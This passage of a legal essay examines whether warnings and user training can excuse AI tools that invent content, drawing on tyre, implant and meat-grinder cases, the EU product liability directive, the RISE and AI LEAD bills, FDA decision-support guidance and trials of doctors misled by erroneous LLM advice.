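The dissenters, led by Justice Hecht, agreed that comment j was wrong but objected that this warning left hardly any risk. There had been only one other injury claim involving a tyre with such a label, and the better bead would have made an explosion less likely but not impossible. They also thought it unfair to make careful buyers pay higher prices to compensate careless ones. Their first point has some support in the record. Goodrich had faced 34 other lawsuits over mismatched tyres, and by its account 33 of them involved tyres without the picture. The label may well have prevented accidents, but estimating how many would require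 knowing how many tyres of each kind were in use.

The judges' underlying disagreement was about how much risk remains after a warning, which can be measured for an AI tool. In the hospital example, trained doctors miss one false drug every five days. If they missed one every ten years, Hecht's argument would be much harder to answer.

A duty to train users gives providers a way to bring back comment j. Comment j assumed that people would follow a warning, and providers can now argue that this assumption is reasonable because deployers have to prepare their staff. Martinez's accident suggests a limit to this argument. He already knew that mismatched tyres were very dangerous, but he had no sign that the wheel in front of him was the wrong size, because its maker had put the size in small letters on the inner side, where dirt covered it. A course on tyre safety would not have told him the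 wheel's size, just as a course on invented drugs does not tell a doctor which drug in the summary is false.

### Karnaukh's answer by type of defect

Karnaukh argues that the effect of a warning depends on the type of defect. A warning can never cure a manufacturing defect. If a chocolate bar contains a piece of nutshell that breaks a customer's tooth, the producer is liable even if the wrapper carries the notice "May contain nut shells". If the notice removed liability, the customer's right to a safe product would be reduced to a right to know that it might be unsafe.

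For a design risk, Karnaukh asks whether a safer design was technically and economically feasible. If it was, the product is still defective, whatever is on the label. If it was not, a clear and specific warning may be enough. For example, no manufacturer can make a condom that gives complete protection, so an accurate notice about this properly addresses the remaining risk.

He relies partly on *The Use and Abuse of Warnings in Products Liability*, a 1976 article by Aaron Twerski and three co-authors that Abrams also cited. He takes from it the point that warnings do little for people whose attention slips. But Twerski and his co-authors accepted that a warning can often bring a risk down to an acceptable level, and preferred a design change where it would sharply reduce the danger at little cost.

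Karnaukh's argument provides the method missing from Recital 31, but it goes beyond the directive's wording. The directive has no test of reasonable alternative design, and under Article 7(3) a better product is not enough to make another one defective. A European court could also find a product defective without proof of a safer design, if the danger was greater than the public should have to accept. But Karnaukh reports that courts in EU countries do use elements of American risk-benefit analysis in design cases. The feasibility of a safer design is therefore likely to matter a great deal in Europe, though the claimant need not always prove it.

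### Whether an invented answer is a malfunction

If a made-up drug in an AI summary is a manufacturing defect, the provider is liable however careful it was and whatever its manual contained. One argument for treating it as a manufacturing defect is that the summary departs from what the provider intended, much as an exploding bottle departs from what the bottler intended. The provider wanted the summariser to list only real drugs, and perhaps built a filter for that purpose.

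This argument wrongly treats each summary as a separate product, when the product is the software and every copy has the same tendency to err. Accepting the argument would also perversely make a provider with a filter automatically liable for every error the filter missed, while a competitor without one could claim that its tool had worked as designed. Abrams made a similar objection in Uloth's case to a rule under which only machines that failed to work as intended could be negligently designed. She wrote that such a rule would discourage designers from trying to reduce hazards.

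It makes more sense to treat the error rate as a result of the design. The provider chose a model that composes text instead of copying it, and decided how much checking to build around it. The provider can know roughly how many summaries will be wrong, even if it may not be able to predict which ones.

European courts do not have to choose a category, but a similar question arises under the rules on proof. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The patient's lawyer would argue that a drug entry with no basis is as obvious a malfunction as an exploding bottle. The provider would have to reply that occasional false entries are normal for this kind of software, an awkward argument in a case about safety.

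Under Recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a provider that described the problem in its own manual can hardly rely on that defence.

### What a safer model would be

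In a state that follows section 2(b), the patient must show that the provider could have used a reasonable alternative design. Showing that the model made a mistake is not enough, and a perfect model does not count as an alternative if nobody could build one. Changes to the software around the model are more promising. The summariser could copy the medicines from the prescribing record, link each drug to its place in the file, or leave a gap where it finds no source. The best evidence would be a competitor's tool that already did this when the provider sold its own, just as other tyre makers had changed their beads before Goodrich did.

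The alternative must also be safer overall. Under comment f, a design does not qualify if it would have prevented this injury but introduced other dangers that are just as great. Suppose the hospital's 400 daily summaries list 2,000 drugs, two of them false, and an automatic check catches nine in ten false entries but also one in a hundred real ones. If the check deletes what it catches, it removes about two false drugs a day and 20 real ones, which could easily be worse than having no check. If it marks those entries for a doctor instead, doctors must compare about 22 entries a day with the file. This takes eleven minutes at half a minute each, compared with twenty hours for checking every summary. Whether the alternative is reasonable therefore depends on whether the check deletes entries or marks them for review.

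Courts also consider a product's usefulness, and they do not require a manufacturer to destroy it to make the product safer. A general chatbot that refused every question about medicines would cause fewer injuries of one kind, but many people would lose helpful answers. In Texas, under *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a claimant must show both that a safer alternative existed and that the product's risks outweigh its utility. The summariser's provider could therefore point to the time its tool saves, though that would be a better argument against replacing the model than against adding a link to the patient's file.

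The date of the comparison can matter because AI improves quickly. Under the American test, courts consider what was feasible when the provider sold the product. Under the directive, they also consider the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a fix becomes practical a year after the sale, a European provider that could have sent it out may have to explain why it did not. A better version would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

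Proving any of this is harder for software than for a tyre. Martinez's expert could cite a competitor's patent application from 1955 and Goodrich's own test from 1976. A patient suing over a model needs error rates and test results that may exist only on the provider's computers. The directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, and need not explain how the AI system works.

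### Walters v. OpenAI

The provider won one American case about an invented answer, partly because of warnings. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The chatbot falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The ABA Journal reported that Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on 19 May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice.

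Cason also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The journalist had seen disclaimers about inaccurate answers, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he did not believe this one. Cason also rejected the idea that a provider is automatically liable for everything its model invents, as the law professor Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

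The ruling does not settle whether a warning can excuse an unsafe design. In defamation law, a warning can affect what the words mean, and words that no reasonable reader would take as a statement of fact do not defame anyone. But a patient whose doctor withholds the right treatment because of a summary is injured no matter how a reasonable reader would have understood it. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, whereas a manufacturer's state of mind is irrelevant to strict product liability.

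The facts were also unusually favorable to the warnings, because the one person who read the false summary did not believe it. Product cases usually begin with someone who did not notice a warning, forgot it or had no time to act on it. The decision does not bind courts in other states, and the European directive does not cover harm to reputation alone. The decision does show that a warning to the user can count against someone else's claim, since OpenAI's disclaimers went to the journalist and counted against Walters.

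### The liability rules beside the AI Act

Under both the AI Act and product liability law, a provider should not offer a warning in place of a feasible safer design. Article 9(5) of the Act requires high-risk providers to consider design first, while comment l and Recital 31 limit what a warning can excuse after an injury. Injured people can also use the Act in claims under the directive, because the court presumes a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that skipped a feasible fix and recommended a training course could face both a fine and this presumption, which it could try to rebut. Complying with the Act would help the provider but would not guarantee success, because a product can meet the regulations and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

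The Act and the directive cover different failures, however.

| Failure | AI Act's design-first duty | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A summary lists a false drug and a patient is disabled | Yes, from August 2028, if the tool is a high-risk medical device | Yes, if the tool is defective |
| A CV-ranking tool rejects parents for career gaps | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| A general chatbot gives someone at home a dangerous dose | No | Yes, if the chatbot is defective |
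| A chatbot invents a sales figure and a company closes a branch | No | No |

Product liability law partly fills the gap in the AI Act in the case of the dangerous dose. The chatbot company may have to pay damages if it relied on a disclaimer when people were entitled to expect a safer product. But it can decide that paying an occasional claim is cheaper than changing the product, and an award of damages does not require a redesign. The company that received the invented sales figure has to rely on its contract with the provider and on its own checks, including training.

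Neither the Act nor the directive settles how much training carried out by someone else should count in a provider's favour. The Act lets a provider consider the training it can expect from deployers, and a court may consider the intended users when it decides how safe a product should be. A provider could use both provisions to argue that its tool is safe enough when trained people use it. A test with planted errors, like the one suggested for the CV tool, would support that argument much better than the number of course certificates.

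## Liability when the person warned is a professional or an employer

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product could hurt. In the hospital example, the patient is at risk, but the provider warned the hospital and its doctors. Courts sometimes let a manufacturer warn an expert instead of the consumer, and they may expect less of the manufacturer when the user or the employer already knows about the danger. Training duties strengthen both arguments, because they give a provider reason to expect that someone at the hospital knows what can go wrong.

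### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn a consumer by warning the professional who decides how to use the product. American courts developed the rule for prescription drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. They reasoned that a prescribing doctor knows the drug's dangers and the patient's history and can weigh one against the other, which few patients could do from a leaflet.

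The Supreme Court of Canada set out the rule and its limits in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995, reproduced in Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner, *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice*, 2022). The rule covers highly technical products meant for use only under expert supervision, and products whose maker cannot realistically warn the consumer directly before use. The manufacturer must warn the professional of specific dangers in ordinary use that it knows or ought to know about, including those it discovers after the sale. A note summariser for hospitals fits the rule fairly well, since the patient may not know that the doctor is using one.

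The rule that a manufacturer need only warn the doctor fits a general chatbot less well. Leon and Tape (2004), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, describe a New Jersey decision that did not let drug makers rely on the rule if they advertised a prescription drug directly to consumers. No other American court seemed to have followed the decision by 2004. But a company that promotes its chatbot to the public for health questions could face the same objection if it claimed that it only had to warn doctors.

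The sophisticated user doctrine goes further and can excuse a manufacturer from warning at all. It applies when users know of a danger, or should know of it because of their trade. In 2008 the Supreme Court of California applied it to a certified air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when a common refrigerant gets hot. Technicians with his training were supposed to know about the gas, so the manufacturer did not have to warn him, even if he didn't know. A related rule lets a supplier rely on a knowledgeable employer to warn its own workers, if that reliance is reasonable.

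A provider could argue that doctors who have taken a course on hallucination should know that summaries contain false entries, but they know this only in general terms. In *Hollis* the court relied on an earlier case about an engineer who was sealing his basement floor with lacquer. He had read three labels warning that the product was flammable, and he turned down the thermostat so the furnace would not start. But he left the pilot light on, and the lacquer caught fire and exploded. The manufacturer was liable because none of the labels mentioned pilot lights.

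Canadian law also makes it hard to excuse a missing warning by pointing to the buyer's expertise. In *Bow Valley Husky (Bermuda) Ltd v Saint John Shipbuilding Ltd*, a 1997 case about a fire on an oil rig, the shipbuilder argued that the rig's owner knew as much as it did about how flammable a pipe covering was. Justice McLachlin held, and the majority did not disagree, that the buyer must have fully understood the risk and accepted it, not merely known that some risk existed. On that standard, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would do little to protect a provider that knew which mistakes its tool tends to make.

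### What Dow Corning knew and the surgeon did not

Susan Hollis received breast implants in 1983 to correct a congenital deformity. Her surgeon, Dr Birch, did not mention that they might rupture. The next year she began a baker's course that required vigorous movement of her upper body, and in 1985 she noticed a lump and pain. Another surgeon found that the right implant had ruptured but could not find its envelope. Her condition got worse, and in 1987 she had a double mastectomy.

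Dow Corning's warnings to doctors in 1976 and 1979 mentioned implant rupture only from "abnormal squeezing or trauma". In 1985 it warned that implants could also rupture in normal use, and described what loose gel could do inside the body. But it had known since at least 1979 that loose gel could cause harmful reactions, and between 1976 and 1984 doctors had sent it 78 reports of unexplained ruptures.

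Dow argued that it had no duty to pass on these reports of ruptures until it had reached firm conclusions about the cause. The court rejected this and held that Dow should have been concerned because the ruptures were unexplained. A manufacturer can use the learned intermediary rule only if the professional's knowledge "approximates that of the manufacturer". Birch knew far less than Dow, so the rule did not protect Dow.

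Dow also argued that Birch might not have passed on a better warning. Under the rule, Dow would not have been liable if it had fully informed Birch and he had kept quiet. But the majority refused to make Hollis prove what her surgeon would have done with information he never received. Otherwise a patient could lose against the doctor, who had acted reasonably on what he knew, and then lose against the manufacturer because the doctor might have stayed silent. Two dissenting judges accepted the majority's account of the intermediary rule but thought that Hollis still had to show that Dow's failure to warn Birch adequately had caused her injury.

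### Whether an AI provider can tell the doctor enough

The summariser's provider cannot predict which summary will list a drug that isn't in the patient's file. After *Hollis*, this does not excuse it from disclosing what it knows. Dow could not predict which implant would rupture either, and the court thought Dow could easily have added a note about the unexplained ruptures and their possible effects. An AI provider can likewise disclose how often its tool makes this error, in what kinds of file, and what hospitals have reported since the sale.

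Such details can help doctors find most of the errors by checking far fewer summaries. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 400 daily summaries concern patients with more than ten medicines, and 1 in 25 of those summaries contains a false drug entry, compared with 1 in 900 of the rest. The average is still 1 in 200, or two false entries a day. But four-fifths of the false entries are in those 40 summaries, which doctors could check in two hours, compared with twenty hours for all 400. A provider that knew this and disclosed only the average would be in much the same position as Dow.

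Keeping the doctors' knowledge close to the provider's is harder. The provider may receive error reports from a hundred hospitals, while each doctor sees only her own cases. If the provider replaces the model in June, a course the doctors took in March describes a tool they no longer use. Because the duty to warn is ongoing, the provider would have to send new error rates with each significant update, and the hospital would have to get busy doctors to read them.

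Even full disclosure might not justify applying the learned intermediary rule to an AI summariser. If a doctor knows that a contraceptive raises the risk of stroke, she can ask whether her patient smokes and prescribe something else. Knowing the summariser's error rate does not spare her from opening every file to check for mistakes. She knows as much as the provider, which satisfies the condition in *Hollis*, but she cannot exercise the individual judgement that was the reason for relying on her. She is checking the provider's output, and in trials doctors with AI training have still followed wrong suggestions.

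The rule also covers only the duty to warn. It gives a provider no answer to the claim that a safer design was feasible.

### A meat grinder without its guard

Unlike prescribing doctors, employers can change the product or the way people work with it. In 1993, seventeen-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder at a supermarket called Super Associated. Hobart had made the grinder with a safety guard in or before 1961. According to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, three rivets held the guard in place for more than 30 years, until Super removed it a few weeks before the accident. Liriano had worked there for a week, used the grinder two or three times and received no instruction.

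The trial court dismissed Liriano's claim that the design was defective. Under New York's substantial modification defence, a manufacturer is generally not liable for the design of a safe product that someone else later makes dangerous. Hobart knew that buyers were removing guards, and since 1962 it had put a warning about this on new machines, but Liriano's machine did not have one. In 1998 New York's highest court ruled that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about such a modification even when it is not liable for the design. It also held that the need for a warning depends on what the injured worker knew, not on what his employer knew.

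The following year, a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the verdict for Liriano in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*. The court accepted that most people know meat grinders are dangerous, but reasoned that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. For example, a sign can tell drivers that a road is steep, which they can see for themselves, or that there is a flatter road nearby. Liriano may have known that the grinder could injure him, but not that it was supposed to have a guard and that he could ask for one.

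Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a partner in a law firm, thought the decision had no basis in precedent or common sense. They objected in particular that the jury could assume a label would have prevented the accident, although Liriano could not read English. Judge Newman, who agreed with the result, also doubted that a new supermarket employee could insist on a safer machine as easily as a driver can take another road. Later plaintiffs have not always succeeded. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 decision that rejected both the design claim and the warning claim of a butcher's apprentice whose co-workers had removed a guard to speed up the work.

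The first jury in Liriano's case assigned Hobart 5 per cent of the two companies' responsibility and Super 95 per cent. A second jury then found that Liriano bore one-third of the fault. If the companies share the remaining two-thirds in the same proportion, Liriano would bear about $33,300 of a $100,000 loss, Super $63,300 and Hobart $3,300.

The figures support placing nearly all the responsibility for an AI tool's failure on a deployer with untrained staff only if the deployer has also removed a safeguard, as Super did. A jury might well reach a similar split if the provider had built an automatic check of the medicines, and the hospital had switched it off to save time and had an untrained doctor use the tool. But nobody disputed that Hobart's grinder was safe with its guard on. A summariser sold without any check is like a grinder sold without a guard, and the judges expressly left that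 case open. The jury also gave no separate figure for the lack of instruction, so the verdict does not show what share of responsibility an employer would bear for poor training if it had not removed a safeguard.

The case shows that a provider that briefs the hospital's managers may not have done enough, because under the New York rule their knowledge does not count as the worker's. In the hospital, the user and the injured person are different people, so a court would have to decide whose knowledge matters. The doctor's is the sensible choice, since only she can act on the warning. An on-screen notice that the medicines check is off would reach every doctor, including the one who missed the course. It would also give the second kind of message, that a safer way of working exists.

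### Shared fault under the European directive

Percentages like these have a different effect under the EU's 2024 product liability directive. Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the damage was partly the fault of the injured person or of anyone for whom that person is responsible. But when a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, the provider's liability to the injured person stays the same. A hospital is a third party in this sense, and a patient is not responsible for her hospital or doctor.

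Suppose the patient's loss is €100,000, the summariser is defective, and a court would put 95 per cent of the fault on the hospital for failing to train its staff. The provider still owes the patient €100,000. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider would owe €5,000, and the patient would have to get the other €95,000 from the hospital.

The result changes if the patient was careless herself, for example if a nurse showed her the list of medicines at an earlier appointment and she confirmed it without reading it. If a court puts 20 per cent of the fault on her, it can reduce what the provider owes to €80,000. The hospital's conduct is not a ground for reducing that amount further.

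The hospital does not necessarily escape. Article 13 leaves national rules on contribution in place, so a provider that has paid the patient can sue the hospital for its share, if national law allows such a claim. In the example without any fault by the patient, it could seek €95,000. If the hospital can pay only €40,000, the provider bears the other €60,000 and the patient keeps her full compensation. (The directive's own article on recourse, Article 14, covers claims between businesses that are liable under the directive, such as the maker of a product and the maker of a component. A hospital that merely uses the tool is not one of them.)

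A training duty therefore matters mostly in the second dispute, between the provider and the hospital. The provider will ask for course records and duty rosters to show that the hospital was at fault. The hospital will answer that no course could have made up for the missing check. A reimbursement clause in their contract can settle the dispute in advance.

A provider can avoid Article 13 in two ways. The article applies only when both a defect and a third party contributed to the damage, so the provider can argue that the hospital's conduct was the only cause, for example because the hospital disabled a check that would have caught the error. The provider can also argue that the tool was safe enough for trained doctors and therefore not defective. If a court accepts either argument, Article 13 does not apply and the patient has no claim against the provider.

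### The RISE Act

The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give some AI developers immunity when professionals use their products. Like the learned intermediary rule, it relies on an informed expert, but its protection is much broader.

The immunity applies when a "learned professional" uses an AI product in serving a client. Such a person must have specialised training and a licence or similar authorisation, owe clients a duty of care, and exercise independent judgement when using tools. Doctors and lawyers qualify. Most recruiters and programmers do not, because they need no licence. Developers might lose the immunity if a professional fails to exercise independent judgement. A patient might argue, for example, that a doctor who accepted every summary unread had failed to do so. A court could respond that the definition describes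 the profession rather than an individual doctor's conduct.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current. The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's peers do. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including the hidden text it receives before a user's question. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

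The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use". The word "known" makes this duty weaker than the one in *Hollis*, which also covers dangers that a manufacturer ought to know about. A developer that tests little has less to disclose, although its model card would still have to match those of its peers.

After releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, the developer has 30 days to update its documents. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that its summariser has begun to insert false entries for blood thinners. A patient hurt on 10 April could use the delay against the developer only by showing that an update would have prevented the injury, and a patient hurt on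 20 March could not use it at all. At two false entries a day, the hospital would receive 60 in the 30 days before the deadline, and doctors who catch nine in ten would miss six.

The immunity covers ordinary negligence but not recklessness or wilful misconduct, and it applies to design as well as warnings. A developer could describe a failure mode in its documentation, fail to make an inexpensive fix and still be immune, unless a court considered this reckless. The documentation would give the patient some evidence of recklessness, because it would prove that the developer knew about the failure mode. But recklessness is much harder to prove than the existence of a reasonable alternative design.

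The bill would override state law wherever the developer is immune. Claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would still be allowed, as would claims arising from use outside professional services. Someone who took a dangerous dose at home on a chatbot's advice could therefore sue the developer, while a patient whose doctor had relied on the same advice could not.

Senator Cynthia Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that current law discourages investment because developers face different rules in each state and can face claims even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. She denies that her bill gives blanket immunity, since developers would receive immunity only if they disclosed how their models work. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give, a responsibility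 judges have already enforced by sanctioning lawyers for invented citations.

The disclosure would be a gain because few hospitals can demand a supplier's hidden instructions, and the bill would make them public. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill for this reason. He worried that a company could keep its secrets by accepting liability, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that firms might redact too much.

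A more basic objection is that the client could sue only the professional or the professional's employer, and would normally have to prove negligence. If the doctor checked the summary as carefully as anyone could expect and still missed the false drug, she was not negligent, and the patient may receive nothing. The majority in *Hollis* refused to accept a gap of this kind. The gap would also arise in the situation Lummis uses to justify the bill, where a trained professional has used the tool responsibly. Better training would make negligence harder for the patient to prove, while the developer would stay immune.

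### The AI LEAD Act

Three months later Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed nearly the opposite. Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares an AI system to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. The developer would also be liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken care. People claiming careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill covers financial harm as well as injury, and would leave stronger state protections in place.

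Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Poor training is neither, so if the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to grant a hospital's request to be dismissed from the case if its only failing was poor staff training. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the hospital could have to pay in its place and then seek reimbursement, which gives hospitals a reason to check a developer's finances before buying. Terms in a developer's contract with a deployer would also be unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited the developer's liability. The bill would not obviously displace ordinary malpractice law, so the patient could probably still sue a careless doctor or hospital under state law.

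The three sets of rules give very different results for the same loss of 100,000 euros or dollars. The table covers a case in which the summariser is defective, the patient was not at fault and the developer has met all the RISE Act's conditions.

| Rules | If the doctor was careless | If the doctor was careful |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Provider owes 100,000 and may seek a share from the hospital | Provider owes 100,000 |
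| RISE Act | Only the doctor or hospital can owe anything | Probably nobody owes anything |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer owes 100,000; a malpractice claim is probably also possible | Developer owes 100,000 |

On 3 August 2026, eight months after the RISE Act was supposed to take effect, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both American bills as only introduced. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. Until Congress acts, an American patient's claim against a provider depends mainly on state law, including how far the state's courts apply the learned intermediary rule to software.

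## Medicine and the reliance on doctors to catch errors

American law relies on doctors to catch AI errors, both in the rules for putting a tool on sale and in lawsuits by patients. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health care professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided the professional can check the basis for the advice. This exemption makes sense only if doctors who can check the advice usually notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in several trials, some with doctors who had taken courses on AI, and the doctors missed many errors.

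### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act, which Congress added in December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, explains it in guidance for software developers. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current version, software must meet all four of these criteria:

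1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
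4. Its purpose is to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that meets the criteria is not a device, so its provider does not have to follow the device rules, which for many products include FDA review before sale. Software that makes recommendations to patients cannot qualify. The government can end the exemption for a product that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

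For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works and how they tested it, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. The agency links this criterion to automation bias and distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her.

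The FDA lists patient reports and summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion, so the hospital's note summariser might qualify. It would also have a fair claim to meet the fourth criterion if it linked every drug to the patient's file, but a weak one if it only listed the drugs. The exemption therefore gives providers a reason to improve their design by making the output easier to check.

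A tool for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time for an independent review. A provider that sold the summariser for stroke care would have to treat it as a device. If the provider sold the same software for routine ward rounds, it might not have to, even though a doctor could still open the same summary when a stroke patient arrives.

The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible and does not require proof that doctors catch its errors. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. In its examples, the agency expects the doctor to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or clinical studies behind the advice. This means the medical training doctors already have, rather than a course on how a particular AI tool fails.

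### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance kept the exemption fairly narrow. The guidance said that software was a device if it gave a doctor one selected answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA removed both statements in a revision it issued on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. The agency replaced that revision with another version on 29 January.

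The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is a program that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA would still intend to oversee it as a device.

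Lawyers describe this change in different ways. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats software that gives a single recommendation as now eligible for the exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger read the text more closely and point out that such software still fails the third criterion, and that the FDA has only chosen not to act. Providers get the same result under either reading for now, but the FDA can reverse that choice without Congress.

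The FDA also asks for less detailed disclosure. Developers may summarise their general approach and should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the doctor. This makes some sense, since doctors have little time to read between patients. But Gonzalez and Newberger note that it also suits companies that want to protect their technology, and doctors cannot review information that a company leaves out.

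Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation, because many of the old policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger are more worried and ask whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. The change on single answers seems the most important for catching errors, because a doctor who sees four possible antibiotics has to choose between them but can accept a single suggestion without comparing it with anything.

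Cooley also objects to the FDA keeping its concern about automation bias. Cooley argues that the agency supports this concern with one engineering paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the concern has much better support than the FDA cites.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Two trials led from Lahore, Pakistan, tested doctors who had all been trained to use large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports one in which 60 doctors had 75 minutes to work on up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use an LLM as well as conventional reference sources, and the rest had only the conventional sources. Graders marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the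 next steps.

Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Doctors either failed to get its best answer or replaced good advice with something worse.

This is a strong argument for giving doctors such tools, but the researchers did not plant any errors. Qazi and colleagues planted some in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. For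 half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss in the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

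Part of this loss may come from a lack of correct advice rather than from automation bias. Doctors who received wrong advice might have scored lower even if they had spotted and ignored the errors, because the other group had correct advice to help them. The trial had no group without an LLM, so it cannot separate the effect of being misled from the effect of having no help.

Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither measures the effect of training. The 27.5-point gain came from access to an LLM, and the 14-point loss came from errors in its advice. Without the course, the doctors who saw those errors might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, likewise concludes that the trial with planted errors shows that training did not prevent the loss in these doctors, not that training is ineffective.

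A hospital deciding whether to pay for a 20-hour course needs to know how much worse its doctors would do without it, which these trials cannot show. The lack of an untrained group matters much less for a provider that relies on training to make its tool safe enough, because the provider has to show how much risk remains after the course. Errors in the advice still had a large effect after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most hospitals are likely to give every doctor.

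Comparing the Lahore trial with an earlier American one cannot show what the training did. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 doctors with and without GPT-4, and training was not part of the experiment. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the median score, which was 76% with it and 74% without, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The Lahore doctors gained much more, and their course may be the reason, but they also had far more room to improve. Without an LLM, doctors scored 42.6% in the Pakistani trial and 74% in the American one. The two trials also differed in their participants and setting.

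### What medical experience adds

A doctor may recognise bad advice because she knows medicine well, whether or not she knows much about AI. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. According to Sánchez, the radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the product was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

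| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
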